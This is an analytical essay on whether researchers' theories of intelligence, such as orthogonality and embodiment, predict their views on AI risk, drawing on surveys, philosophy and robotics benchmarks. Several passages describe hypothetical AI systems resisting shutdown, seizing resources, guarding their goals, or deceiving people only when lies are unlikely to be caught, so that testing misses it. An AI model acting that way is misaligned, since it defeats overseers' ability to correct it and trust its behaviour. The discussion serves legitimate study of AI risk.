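| Specialty | Rejected the alignment argument | Rejected the instrumental argument | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
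| Reinforcement learning | 30% | 42% | 19 |
| Computer vision | 57% | 47% | 19 |
| NLP | 58% | 45% | 11 |
| Robotics | 38% | 50% | 8 |
| Deep learning | 35% | 32% | 25 |
| All interviewees | 42% | 40% | 91 |

### Reinforcement learning against computer vision

The alignment column seems to contain a striking result. Computer vision researchers were almost twice as likely as reinforcement learning researchers to reject the argument, a gap of 27 percentage points. But each group has only 19 people. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample of this size to another, is

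√[(0.30 × 0.70)/19 + (0.57 × 0.43)/19] ≈ 0.155

or 15.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from −3 to 57 points. The interviews are therefore compatible with an enormous difference between the specialties, with no difference, and even with a slight difference in the other direction. (The 19s count people who answered the question about the instrumental argument. The alignment percentages fit 6 people out of 20 and 12 out of 21, which would narrow the interval by about a point at each end.)

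How many people would Gates have needed? To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 27 points, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.27² ≈ 49

people. With 19 in each group, the chance is only about 41%. A gap of 12 points, like the one in the made-up example, would take roughly 250 people per group.

On the instrumental argument, the same two specialties differ by only 5 points, which is one person. Nine of the 19 computer vision researchers rejected the argument, as did eight of the 19 reinforcement learning researchers. If one specialty were more receptive to worries about AI in general, you would expect a difference on both arguments.

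The choice of which specialties to compare also matters, because the full results cover 12, which can be paired in 66 ways, and chance alone would produce some big gaps. Maheen Shermohammed, who did the statistical analysis, also calculated the correlation between working in each specialty and accepting each of the two arguments. About one of these 24 correlations should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and only one did. People working on safety, privacy, fairness and related topics were more likely to accept the alignment argument (a correlation of 0.23), which is unsurprising because the group included people who already worked on AI safety.

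The groups also overlap. The 12 specialties have 171 members in total, but only about 90 people answered, so the average person belongs to nearly two. A person who works on both reinforcement learning and computer vision counts on both sides of the comparison, which pulls the two percentages together. The overlap also makes the standard error unreliable, because its calculation assumes the groups are separate.

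The results depend on how researchers are assigned to specialties. Shermohammed and Gates also sorted the interviewees by how they described their own work in the interview. Under this sorting, 55% of deep learning researchers rejected the alignment argument instead of 35%, making deep learning one of the least receptive specialties rather than one of the more receptive. None of the correlations between a specialty and accepting an argument passed the threshold.

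The taggers could see what each interviewee worked on, and one of them had conducted the interviews. Many answers were ambiguous, and a tagger who expected reinforcement learning researchers to be sympathetic to the risk arguments might have read an ambiguous answer as agreement.

In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, a commentary on the results, Gates writes that the analyses by field "were chaotic and should not be trusted". Gates still hoped to approach more researchers in reinforcement learning and in inference (a statistical specialty), and expected to be less interested in those in computer vision and optimisation. That seems reasonable, because weak evidence can be good enough for deciding whom to email first.

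### Bodies and rewards

These results are even less informative about theories of intelligence. If people who think intelligence needs a body are less worried about AI, and roboticists tend to think this, then roboticists should reject the arguments more often than other people. At the average rate for interviewees, about three out of eight would have rejected each argument. Of the eight roboticists, three rejected the alignment argument and four rejected the instrumental one, and a difference of one person is too small to be evidence that roboticists reject either argument more often.

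The reinforcement learning group is larger, but its results are mixed. Reinforcement learning researchers rejected the instrumental argument about as often as everyone else (42% against 40%), even though it is about what a goal-seeking system will do to reach its goals and so might seem the most natural argument to a reward theorist. They were more receptive than average only to the alignment argument. Perhaps that is because many of them have written a reward function that went wrong, which can happen to researchers with any theory of intelligence.

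Familiarity with these ideas may also explain some of the 27-point gap. Reinforcement learning researchers were more likely than other interviewees to have heard of AI safety (a correlation of 0.28) and AI alignment (0.29). Interviewees who described their work as computer vision were less likely to have heard of AI safety (−0.29). People who had heard of AI safety were somewhat more likely to accept the alignment argument, though the correlation (0.19) narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

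University rank predicted agreement better than specialty did. People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). It is hard to see why researchers' theories of intelligence would vary with university rank. This correlation was also selected from a large number, so it deserves some of the same suspicion.

### Expecting AGI at all

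Whether people expected AGI to ever arrive predicted their answers better than most specialties did. Expecting AGI correlated at 0.28 with accepting the alignment argument and at 0.27 with accepting the instrumental argument. People who accepted the arguments usually expected AGI, but many who expected AGI still rejected the arguments. Gates describes the belief that AGI will happen as roughly a prerequisite for concern.

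This might explain some of the result for computer vision, because researchers in that specialty were less likely to expect AGI (−0.33). Expectations about AGI are also the most obvious way a theory of intelligence could affect agreement with risk arguments. Among those who thought AGI would never happen, the most common reason was that they couldn't see current progress leading to it. A person might say this because they think today's systems lack something essential to intelligence, or because they find the progress slow.

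The common objections to the two arguments were about engineers and institutions more than about what intelligence is. Some interviewees thought that developers would solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work or catch them in testing. Others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Against the instrumental argument, the usual replies were that nobody would design the system's objective that way and that people or other AIs would monitor it. But Gates didn't ask what intelligence consists of, so some interviewees may have had theories that never came up.

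Opinions about AGI weren't fixed, either. Of the 30 people who said at some point that it would never happen, nine also estimated when it might. Gates presented a case for AGI while asking the question, and about half of those who answered a follow-up email months later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs.

### Later surveys

The research project AI Impacts surveyed far more people in 2022, with 738 respondents. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* breaks down their answers by specialty, among other things. Its written conclusions mention differences by experience, by where people went to university and by how much they had thought about the subject, but none by specialty. Gates had sorted the respondents into specialties by hand, very quickly, and the breakdown used only the first specialty listed for each person. The author calls that part of the analysis "quite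 rough".

The samples were also small. One of the survey's questions about human extinction was answered by 149 people and the other by 162, so ten equal-sized specialties would have had about 15 people each. Gates looked at both these breakdowns and the interviews before calling the results chaotic.

The next survey in the series was much larger, with answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest and used the answers to estimate the speed of progress in each area. They compared views on risk by where respondents studied, whether they worked in universities or industry, how senior they were and how much they had thought about the issue, but not by specialty.

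Some of those comparisons found very little difference. Researchers in universities and in industry both gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similar disaster. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, the share of people most worried about existential risk was also about the same in both groups. But universities and companies can both employ roboticists, so these results don't show whether views differ by specialty.

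The AI Impacts surveys suggest that expecting AGI sooner doesn't guarantee more worry, even if expecting it at all is a prerequisite for worry. In the 2022 survey, respondents collectively gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047, yet the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey included authors from more conferences and journals, but Grace and colleagues found that the newcomers had similar opinions.

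Grace and colleagues have put their anonymised data online, so somebody could probably compare specialties without running a new survey. In 2023, 2,704 people answered the question about long-run outcomes, so a specialty with 5% of them would have about 135 members. That is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gap between that specialty and everyone else, the size of the gap in the made-up example about reward.

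## Whether intelligence can be separated from values

Both arguments that Gates put to AI researchers assume that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have the wrong goal. Some people who dispute this think that intelligence brings good values with it. Others think that a mind without anything like human values couldn't be very intelligent. If either group is right, much of the usual case for worrying about AI fails, so a theory of intelligence could change someone's view of the risk most on this question.

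The case for concern goes like this:

1. Intelligence is skill at reaching goals.
2. That skill doesn't determine which goals a system has.
3. Most goals make power and survival useful.
4. A very capable system with the wrong goal would therefore be dangerous.

### From skill to danger

The claim that intelligence is skill at reaching goals is largely a choice of definition. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, calls a system intelligent if it tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to succeed, whatever the goal is and however the system works inside. Bostrom prefers this kind of definition because he wants to predict what machines will do. He separates intelligence from "rationality", which some philosophers use for something more demanding. His example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except when it will happen on a future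 Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner, which is all Bostrom means by intelligent.

The claim that skill doesn't determine goals is the orthogonality thesis. In standard decision theory the two are separate from the start. An agent rates each action a by its expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

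where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, and U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome. Learning about the world improves P and leaves U alone. An agent that wants to count sand and an agent that wants to cure malaria could therefore agree about every fact.

The formula shows that the separation is coherent in theory. To make it plausible for real machines, Bostrom argues that human minds are a small cluster in a huge space of possible minds. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who in 2008 mocked old science-fiction magazine covers of a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, but it depends on the viewer's mind, and an alien has no reason to share the artists' taste. Bostrom adds that an alien would probably care about food, injury or its young because it had evolved,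 whereas an AI need not care about any of these.

An older philosophical argument comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. This implies that a machine couldn't acquire a new final goal just by learning more. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which Hutter co-wrote, concludes that good goals won't appear automatically as a system gets smarter. Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate action, because an agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. He does allow a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that may not have the memory for a complicated goal, or a highly intelligent one that strongly wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long.

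Instrumental convergence supplies the next step. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will have certain "drives", by which he means tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. In his talk he illustrated them with a chess-playing robot. The robot plays no chess if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computers would improve its play, so it has a reason to take them. It also has a reason to protect its goal, since a future version that preferred draughts would play less chess. (Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading. Nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, though people with all sorts of goals have a reason to do it.)

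Giving a machine a modest goal may not make it much safer. Bostrom imagines a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but if its goal gives no value to anything else it could do, it has no reason to stop.

There are exceptions here too. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Bostrom himself notes that an agent surrounded by equally powerful rivals might not find expansion worthwhile.

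The orthogonality thesis alone doesn't show that superintelligence would be dangerous. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and something can be logically possible but very unlikely, such as a shuffled pack of cards coming out in perfect order. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend this weak thesis and then rely on a stronger one when they estimate the chance of a hostile AI. The essay is right that the two theses are different. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes that by 2014 Bostrom was using instrumental convergence to argue that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating superintelligence. That argument requires reasons to think developers will probably fail to give the AI the values they intend. Bostrom offers one in his 2012 paper, where he says that a simple goal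 such as calculating digits of pi is probably easier to build into a machine than human values are.

People who accept everything up to this point can disagree about how hard it is to give AIs goals aligned with human values. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, still defends the chess robot argument, but says he has seen no evidence that doing this is extremely hard. He adds that simple proposals tend to produce the same bad behaviour in a more complicated form.

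### Mitchell's objection

Melanie Mitchell disputes the premise that intelligence is a skill that could serve any goal. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she discusses four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI, the last of which is that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites research suggesting that the brain structures behind thought are extensively linked to those behind sensation and movement, and that people understand many abstract ideas through models based on their bodies. She also discusses the idea that emotions and supposedly irrational social biases help make intelligence possible.

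She then turns to two well-known thought experiments. In Bostrom's, a superintelligence uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. In Stuart Russell's, a climate control system whose job is to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell says both seem to assume a machine with superhuman intelligence, no basic common sense, and all the speed and precision of a computer.

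Her argument can be reconstructed in three steps. In humans, intelligence is closely connected with emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense. Nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that pure rationality could be separated from these. So we have no good reason to expect a superintelligence that is purely rational and has an arbitrary goal in place of the other traits.

The argument also needs the premise that what holds for humans holds for any general intelligence. A similar premise about horses and pulling power would be false, because a tractor can pull without hunger, fear or a liking for other horses. Mitchell addressed this point in a workshop talk the same year. According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), it would be too hasty to assume that such traits are quirks of human design, when any generally intelligent system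 might need them to some degree. That is fair, but it would be just as hasty to assume that every such system does need them. Mitchell concludes only that it is "not at all clear" that the traits can be separated. This is a reason to doubt the orthogonality thesis for general intelligence, but it doesn't prove the thesis false.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a firmer claim. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and evolved intelligence therefore comes with values. The paper calls scenarios that separate the two highly unrealistic. But the step from evolved intelligence to all intelligence is again the difficult one. (Whether only living things can have drives of their own is a question about bodies, and belongs with that theory.)

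In their catalogue of risk scepticism, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy treat Mitchell mainly as someone who doubts that AI will progress. They call common sense a vague notion and say it is far too early to claim that only humans have it. They say that using the failings of today's AI to argue against general intelligence is like using the faults of a dumbwaiter to prove that nobody will ever build a high-speed lift. This reasonably answers the claim that machines will never have common sense, but Mitchell could accept it and still think that a machine with common sense would also have humanlike values.

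They give a more useful reply to people who expect smarter AIs to be more moral, quoting the observation that high intelligence is no guarantee of morality in humans. Humans have all the connected traits Mitchell describes, including bodies, emotions and a culture, and plenty of clever people have still done terrible things. So even if she is right that intelligence can't exist without emotions and desires, an AI might not have the ones we would want. Her list also includes "a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy", and a machine with those traits might be harder to switch off than a paperclip maker.

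If Mitchell's argument succeeded, it would rule out a machine that single-mindedly pursues a trivial goal, but not one that is ambitious, resentful or loyal to the wrong people.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Vincent Müller, who ran the 2012–13 survey with Bostrom, has a different objection. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), he and Cannon accept, on suitable readings, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They also accept that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. But they argue that "intelligence" has to mean different things in the two claims for both to be true, so the claims can't be combined into an argument that AI threatens human existence.

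People who predict superintelligence have in mind a much greater degree of the general intelligence that humans have. Humans can reflect on their goals. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. The orthogonality thesis, by contrast, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a fixed goal. Existing chess programs have a great deal of instrumental intelligence but threaten nobody, because they have no information about the world beyond the board.

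Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the game and notice its electricity supply, its opponent's weaknesses and the people who might unplug it. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this wouldn't also ask whether winning matters. Believers in the risk suppose that the program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances, but apparently not that it could conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon write that this line "seems to be arbitrary."

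The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that all intelligence is instrumental, so the argument needs only one meaning of intelligence. The Go program thinks about its electricity supply because electricity affects whether it wins. It can also think about whether winning is a good goal, but it needs a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering a switch to preserving ecosystems will compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, so it will nearly always decide not to switch.

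Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would stop it from agreeing. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the statement that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, is false.

He does describe a case in which the paperclip maximiser would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser accepts because this leaves more paperclips. James Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström discuss changes of this kind in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). They say that such cases refute the strong thesis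 that nearly any intelligence and goal can go together in every environment, but not the weak thesis that each pair can go together in some environment. Neither conclusion is very reassuring, since the maximiser changes its goal because of a threat and learns nothing about ethics.

But "better" might have a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's goals. Häggström says this would protect us only if an objectively correct morality existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and discovering it would compel the agent to act on it. He is sceptical, but admits that if all three conditions hold, most of his reply fails. He also admits that part of the reply is circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which is part of what is in dispute.

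Even then people might not be safe. If the correct morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might have strong moral reasons to turn all matter, including us, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström takes this example from Bostrom's 2014 book. Müller and Cannon themselves say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate that position.

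Häggström refutes the charge that the argument depends on a double meaning. A machine needs only means-to-ends reasoning and knowledge of the world to notice a power cable, and Müller and Cannon grant that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible. Their question about where the machine's reflection would stop has an answer, at least for a machine that judges everything else by one settled goal.

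It is less clear that a real superintelligence would be such a machine. Humans are the only general intelligences we know well, and they revise their goals. Bostrom says that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what their values are. Häggström treats this as a kind of confusion, and says the closest human equivalent to a paperclip maximiser, in dedication, is a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. He may be right, but an AI that learns from human writing might start with similarly muddled goals. The expected utility formula doesn't settle whether an agent would keep its goals. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher O. B. Vassend's remark that nothing in the theory prevents an agent from updating its utility function U while its probability function P stays fixed.

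Häggström reports a suggestion from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who pictures a machine's goal as moving through the space of possible goals until it settles. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle almost anywhere. If an objective morality compels every intelligent agent, it could settle in only one place. There could also be a few dozen such places, some good for people and some terrible, and alignment would then mean starting the machine close to a good one. In that case intelligence and values would be connected, but the machine could still settle on a terrible goal.

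### Knowing values and having them

A system that learns from text is a hard case for both sides. Suppose it has read most of what people have written, can accurately predict what they would find cruel, fair or humiliating, and understands human values about as well as anyone does. Could it still not be motivated by those values at all?

Suppose an AI system writes advertisements for a shop and its only goal is sales. An honest advertisement sells 100 kettles. A misleading one sells 120, or none if somebody exposes it. If d is the chance of exposure, the misleading advertisement sells 120 × (1 − d) kettles on average. This is more than 100 when d is below one in six, so the system is honest only when exposure is likely enough.

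Everything the system knows about human values is in P, including that customers hate being deceived, which is why it expects exposure to be so costly. Knowing more about those values might even help it deceive people. For the system to value honesty itself, U would have to change. If U counted each deceived customer as a loss equal to one sale, the misleading advertisement would be worth nothing at best, and the system would choose the honest one however small the chance of exposure.

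Anyone who tested the system only when lies were likely to be exposed would never see it lie, and might conclude that it valued honesty. Bostrom gives a similar warning about a machine that calculates digits of pi. It might promote human welfare while that is the best way to get more digits, and turn against people when it isn't.

Training a language model to predict text rewards it for knowing what people value, but does not by itself reward it for holding those values. To continue a sermon or a swindler's letter well, the model must know what the preacher or the swindler's victim cares about. Further training may then shape how it uses that knowledge. Some people expect alignment to become easier as models get smarter, because we could just ask for the behaviour we want. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that an AI that understands human wellbeing might still not act accordingly, and might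 deceive us. The difference between knowing values and holding them supports their reply, but it doesn't show that training will usually fail to instil them.

Immanuel Kant's followers might object that anyone who really knows an act is wrong has some motive not to do it. Müller and Cannon raise this possibility and ask whether moral insight without motivation is possible. But the advertising system only needs to know facts about people, and it can know what they believe is wrong without sharing those beliefs, as an atheist can be an expert on Leviticus. Häggström says that a Go-playing superintelligence might work out that killing everybody would violate the Ten Commandments and respond, "Yes, but so what". A Kantian can say that this machine hasn't understood morality, but it would be just as dangerous.

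Mitchell's view raises a more serious doubt, that a system without humanlike emotions might never understand people this well. Con artists seem to show that someone can understand feelings without respecting them, but con artists have emotions themselves. Researchers can, however, measure how well AI systems predict people's reactions, and a system needs only enough understanding to achieve its goals, which may be much less than a good friend has.

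### Which theories imply the thesis

The view that intelligence is an abstract capacity for reaching goals comes closest to implying orthogonality. To score near the maximum on Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent must do well in simple environments that reward opposite things. So a very intelligent agent, in their sense, will pursue almost any simple goal it is given. We can't tell from the formula which goal anyone will set, or how likely a mistake is.

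The view that intelligence is learning from reward has a similar implication, since the same learning method can work with different rewards. Whether a learner ends up caring about the reward itself is a separate problem for that theory.

Orthogonality is false by definition if intelligence includes good judgement about goals. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) proposes such a conception, in which agents could judge whether the goals people give them are worthwhile and resist those that aren't. The conception is attractive, but it doesn't make powerful machines safe. A machine with excellent planning and poor judgement would no longer count as fully intelligent, but it could do just as much damage. A machine that can reject a goal it considers worthless, such as making paperclips, can also refuse to let us correct it.

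The theory that intelligence needs a body doesn't settle whether intelligence can be separated from values. A robot has to avoid falling over and running out of power, but it could do both while pursuing nearly any goal. Embodiment counts against orthogonality only when combined with another claim, such as Mitchell's that bodies, emotions and aims are inseparable. The claim that language models lack a world model doesn't settle the question either, because a world model improves a system's predictions and needn't affect its values.

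A researcher's answer to the orthogonality question is also a poor guide to how worried they are. Häggström accepts the argument for existential risk and puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10%. Omohundro shares Häggström's view of intelligence but thinks good goals may not be extremely hard to design. Müller and Cannon reject the argument but still think highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

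## The belief that intelligence requires a body

Hubert Dreyfus thought that intelligence requires a body, and people who agree with him often conclude that fears about AI are overblown. Whether that conclusion follows depends on why they think the body matters.

The simplest reason for this belief is that machines may need bodies to learn how the physical world works. Other people think that a body is part of what intelligence is, so a mind without one makes no more sense than a dance without a dancer. Still others think that life matters more than having a body, because only a living thing, which has to keep itself going or die, can have goals of its own.

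Each belief can lead to the conclusion that AI isn't very dangerous, but only with the help of another premise.

| Belief | How it could lead to low concern | Premise that carries the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Machines need bodies to learn about the world | Good robot bodies are decades away, so dangerous AI is too | AI can't do great harm until it has a good body |
| A body is part of what intelligence is | Software in a data centre has no body, so it isn't intelligent and can't be dangerous | Only something intelligent in this sense can be dangerous |
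| Only living things have goals of their own | AI isn't alive, so it has no goals of its own and won't try to take over | Only something with goals of its own can act against people |

The theory of intelligence doesn't supply the premise in the last column. A person can accept everything on the left and still reject it.

### Brooks and the practical claim

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is the best-known defender in AI of the view that intelligence requires a body. In 1991 he published two papers, "Intelligence without Representation" and "Intelligence without Reason", attacking the way most AI researchers then worked. Their programs solved problems using a simplified description of the world. For example, a program might be told that people can sit or stand on chairs, and have to work out how a hungry person could reach some bananas. Brooks objected that whoever wrote the description had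 already done the hard part, which was recognizing that one of the shapes in a messy room was a chair.

Brooks also appealed to evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects about 450 million years ago, and writing only about 5,000 years ago. Because evolution took some three billion years to produce insects and much less time to get from insects to humans, Brooks inferred that reasoning and language are fairly simple once a creature can sense its surroundings and move around in them. So he built robots from the bottom up, starting with a layer of control that avoided obstacles, then adding one that made the robot wander, and so on. One of his group's robots roamed the offices at MIT collecting empty drink cans.

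The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks, because engineers don't have to develop abilities in the order evolution did. Language models could write passable essays well before anyone had a robot that could reliably fold laundry.

In the 1991 papers, Brooks went beyond the practical claim and wrote that intelligence lies in a creature's interaction with the world. But he never doubted that machines could be intelligent, and in his 2002 book *Flesh and Machines* he argued that people are machines themselves. His scepticism about risk is mostly about timing. In a 2014 essay he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote his explanation that people confuse recent advances in one part of AI with "the enormity and complexity of building sentient volitional intelligence". That explanation doesn't mention bodies, and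 it doesn't depend on believing that intelligence requires one.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a scorecard from mid-2026, Brooks still predicts that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He doesn't expect one with any real idea of its own existence before 2050. He dismisses many videos of humanoid robots as theatre, filmed in "homes" with wide, clear walkways and no people in the way. One of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes, so he has experience with the conditions these videos leave out.

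Hands are a particular obstacle. In 2025, Brooks forecast in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that the dexterity of deployable humanoids would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He gave his reasons later that year in an essay, "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity". Human hands have thousands of touch sensors, and people with numb fingertips struggle even to light a match. But developers were mostly training humanoids on video, which doesn't record what a hand feels.

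### What robots could do in November 2026

Touch may matter less than Brooks thinks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of difficult household tests says he shared Brooks's assumption and expected robots to need force sensing to put a key in a lock or spread peanut butter. But robots at the company Physical Intelligence learned to do both from video demonstrations alone.

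Brooks has also been doubtful about language models. "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way," he told the journalist Samuel Greengard, whose article appears in the forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*. If that were right, you wouldn't expect language models to control robots well.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It then made ten scored attempts at each task, each in a new scene with a different room, lighting and layout.

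OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. Astra succeeded in all 30 attempts at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor belt, but in only 31 of 70 attempts at the other seven tasks. Household chores were much harder. All the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

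Results from real hardware support the same conclusion as those from simulators, which are easier for a robot than a kitchen. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous valid attempts.

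Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the top two places in its ranking of robot controllers, ahead of every system designed for robots. It adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Factories are easier for robots than homes. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for turning camera images and instructions into movements. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) describes a trial with Mercedes-Benz in which this model controlled a humanoid's arms and hands while another model tracked the work. The robot picked and packed parts with a 96% success rate. It moved metal brackets from a bulk bin into containers in the order the production line needed, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026),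 which notes that the company didn't disclose how many trials it ran or how long they took.

Brooks was wrong about language, at least if the hard problems of robotics include walking around a strange room and assembling things. His forecasts about dexterity have held so far. They concern robots that people can buy and rely on, so a robot that fails at three-fifths of its tasks doesn't contradict them. The scores also depend on how the model controls the robot. Anthropic found in 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but did much better when they supervised a trained controller.

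The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that a machine must have a body while it learns, because these models had learned a great deal about the physical world before anyone connected them to a robot. They probably learned it from people who do have bodies, but that means a machine can get the benefits of a body without having one itself.

### What a delay is worth

Perhaps Brooks is right that good robots are decades away, and perhaps AI can't be very dangerous without them. The practical claim would then postpone the danger without removing it, since somebody would eventually build the robots. A made-up example shows how little the wait itself achieves. Suppose that once dangerous AI is possible, the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year. If it becomes possible in 5 years, the chance of a catastrophe within the next century is

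1 − 0.99^95 ≈ 62%

If the lack of good bodies delays it for another 25 years, the chance is

1 − 0.99^70 ≈ 51%

Over a longer period the difference shrinks towards zero. The delay would help much more if people used it for safety research. If 25 extra years of research halved the yearly chance to 0.5%, the figure for the century would fall to about 30%. So a person who accepts the practical claim has reason to think there is time for safety research, which is more a reason to do the research than to ignore it.

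AI could probably also become dangerous before good robots exist. A program without a body can break into computers and persuade or pay people to do things for it. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any physical robot, just as they can already use digital tools. If people buy millions of robots for other purposes, AI agents could then use those and might not need their own.

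### When the body is part of the definition

Better robots don't settle the matter for someone who thinks that a body is part of what intelligence is. On that view, a program running in a data centre isn't intelligent, even if it can outwit everyone. Such a program could still do harm, for example by emptying people's bank accounts.

What counts as a body also matters. *A call for embodied AI* (2024), which argues that scaling up language models won't lead to general intelligence, counts anything as embodied if it can perceive its environment, interact with it and learn from it. One of its examples is a router that learns from the traffic on a telecommunications network. A language model that acted as a personal assistant and kept learning from its user could also qualify, as an embodied agent in a world of symbols. By this standard, plenty of software has a body or could easily get one,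 so the requirement isn't much of a safeguard.

The paper's best-known evidence supports this broad reading. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around, so both saw much the same things. Only the one that walked developed normally. The passive kitten also had a working body, but it couldn't control what it saw. A program can have that kind of control in a simulation or a web browser.

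*A call for embodied AI* is optimistic about safety, saying that alignment would become more natural with embodied agents because people could draw on their instincts for raising children and training pets. But children and puppies are born with many social instincts that a robot wouldn't have. The paper also recommends agents that prioritise their own survival and their bonds with people. Bostrom and Omohundro worry that a machine will try to survive because survival is useful for its other goals, whereas this design would make survival a goal from the start.

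A narrower version of this belief, that a machine would need a human body to have human intelligence, leads to quite different conclusions. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed this version in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. A decade earlier he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients.

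Weizenbaum argued that human understanding depends partly on having a human body and a human upbringing. He thought a computer might parse a shy young man's invitation to dinner but doubted that it could grasp the longing behind it. Giving the computer sensors and motors wouldn't solve this, because its body, needs and childhood would still differ from a human's. He accepted that there might be no limit to how intelligent such a machine could become. But he thought its intelligence would be alien to human concerns, so people shouldn't let it make certain decisions, such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, however well it seemed to perform.

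An obvious objection is that judges regularly rule on lives very unlike their own, as when a childless man hears a custody case. Weizenbaum would have to say that any two people are much more alike than a person and a computer. That seems right, but it makes the matter one of degree, and a defendant might prefer a fair machine to a prejudiced human.

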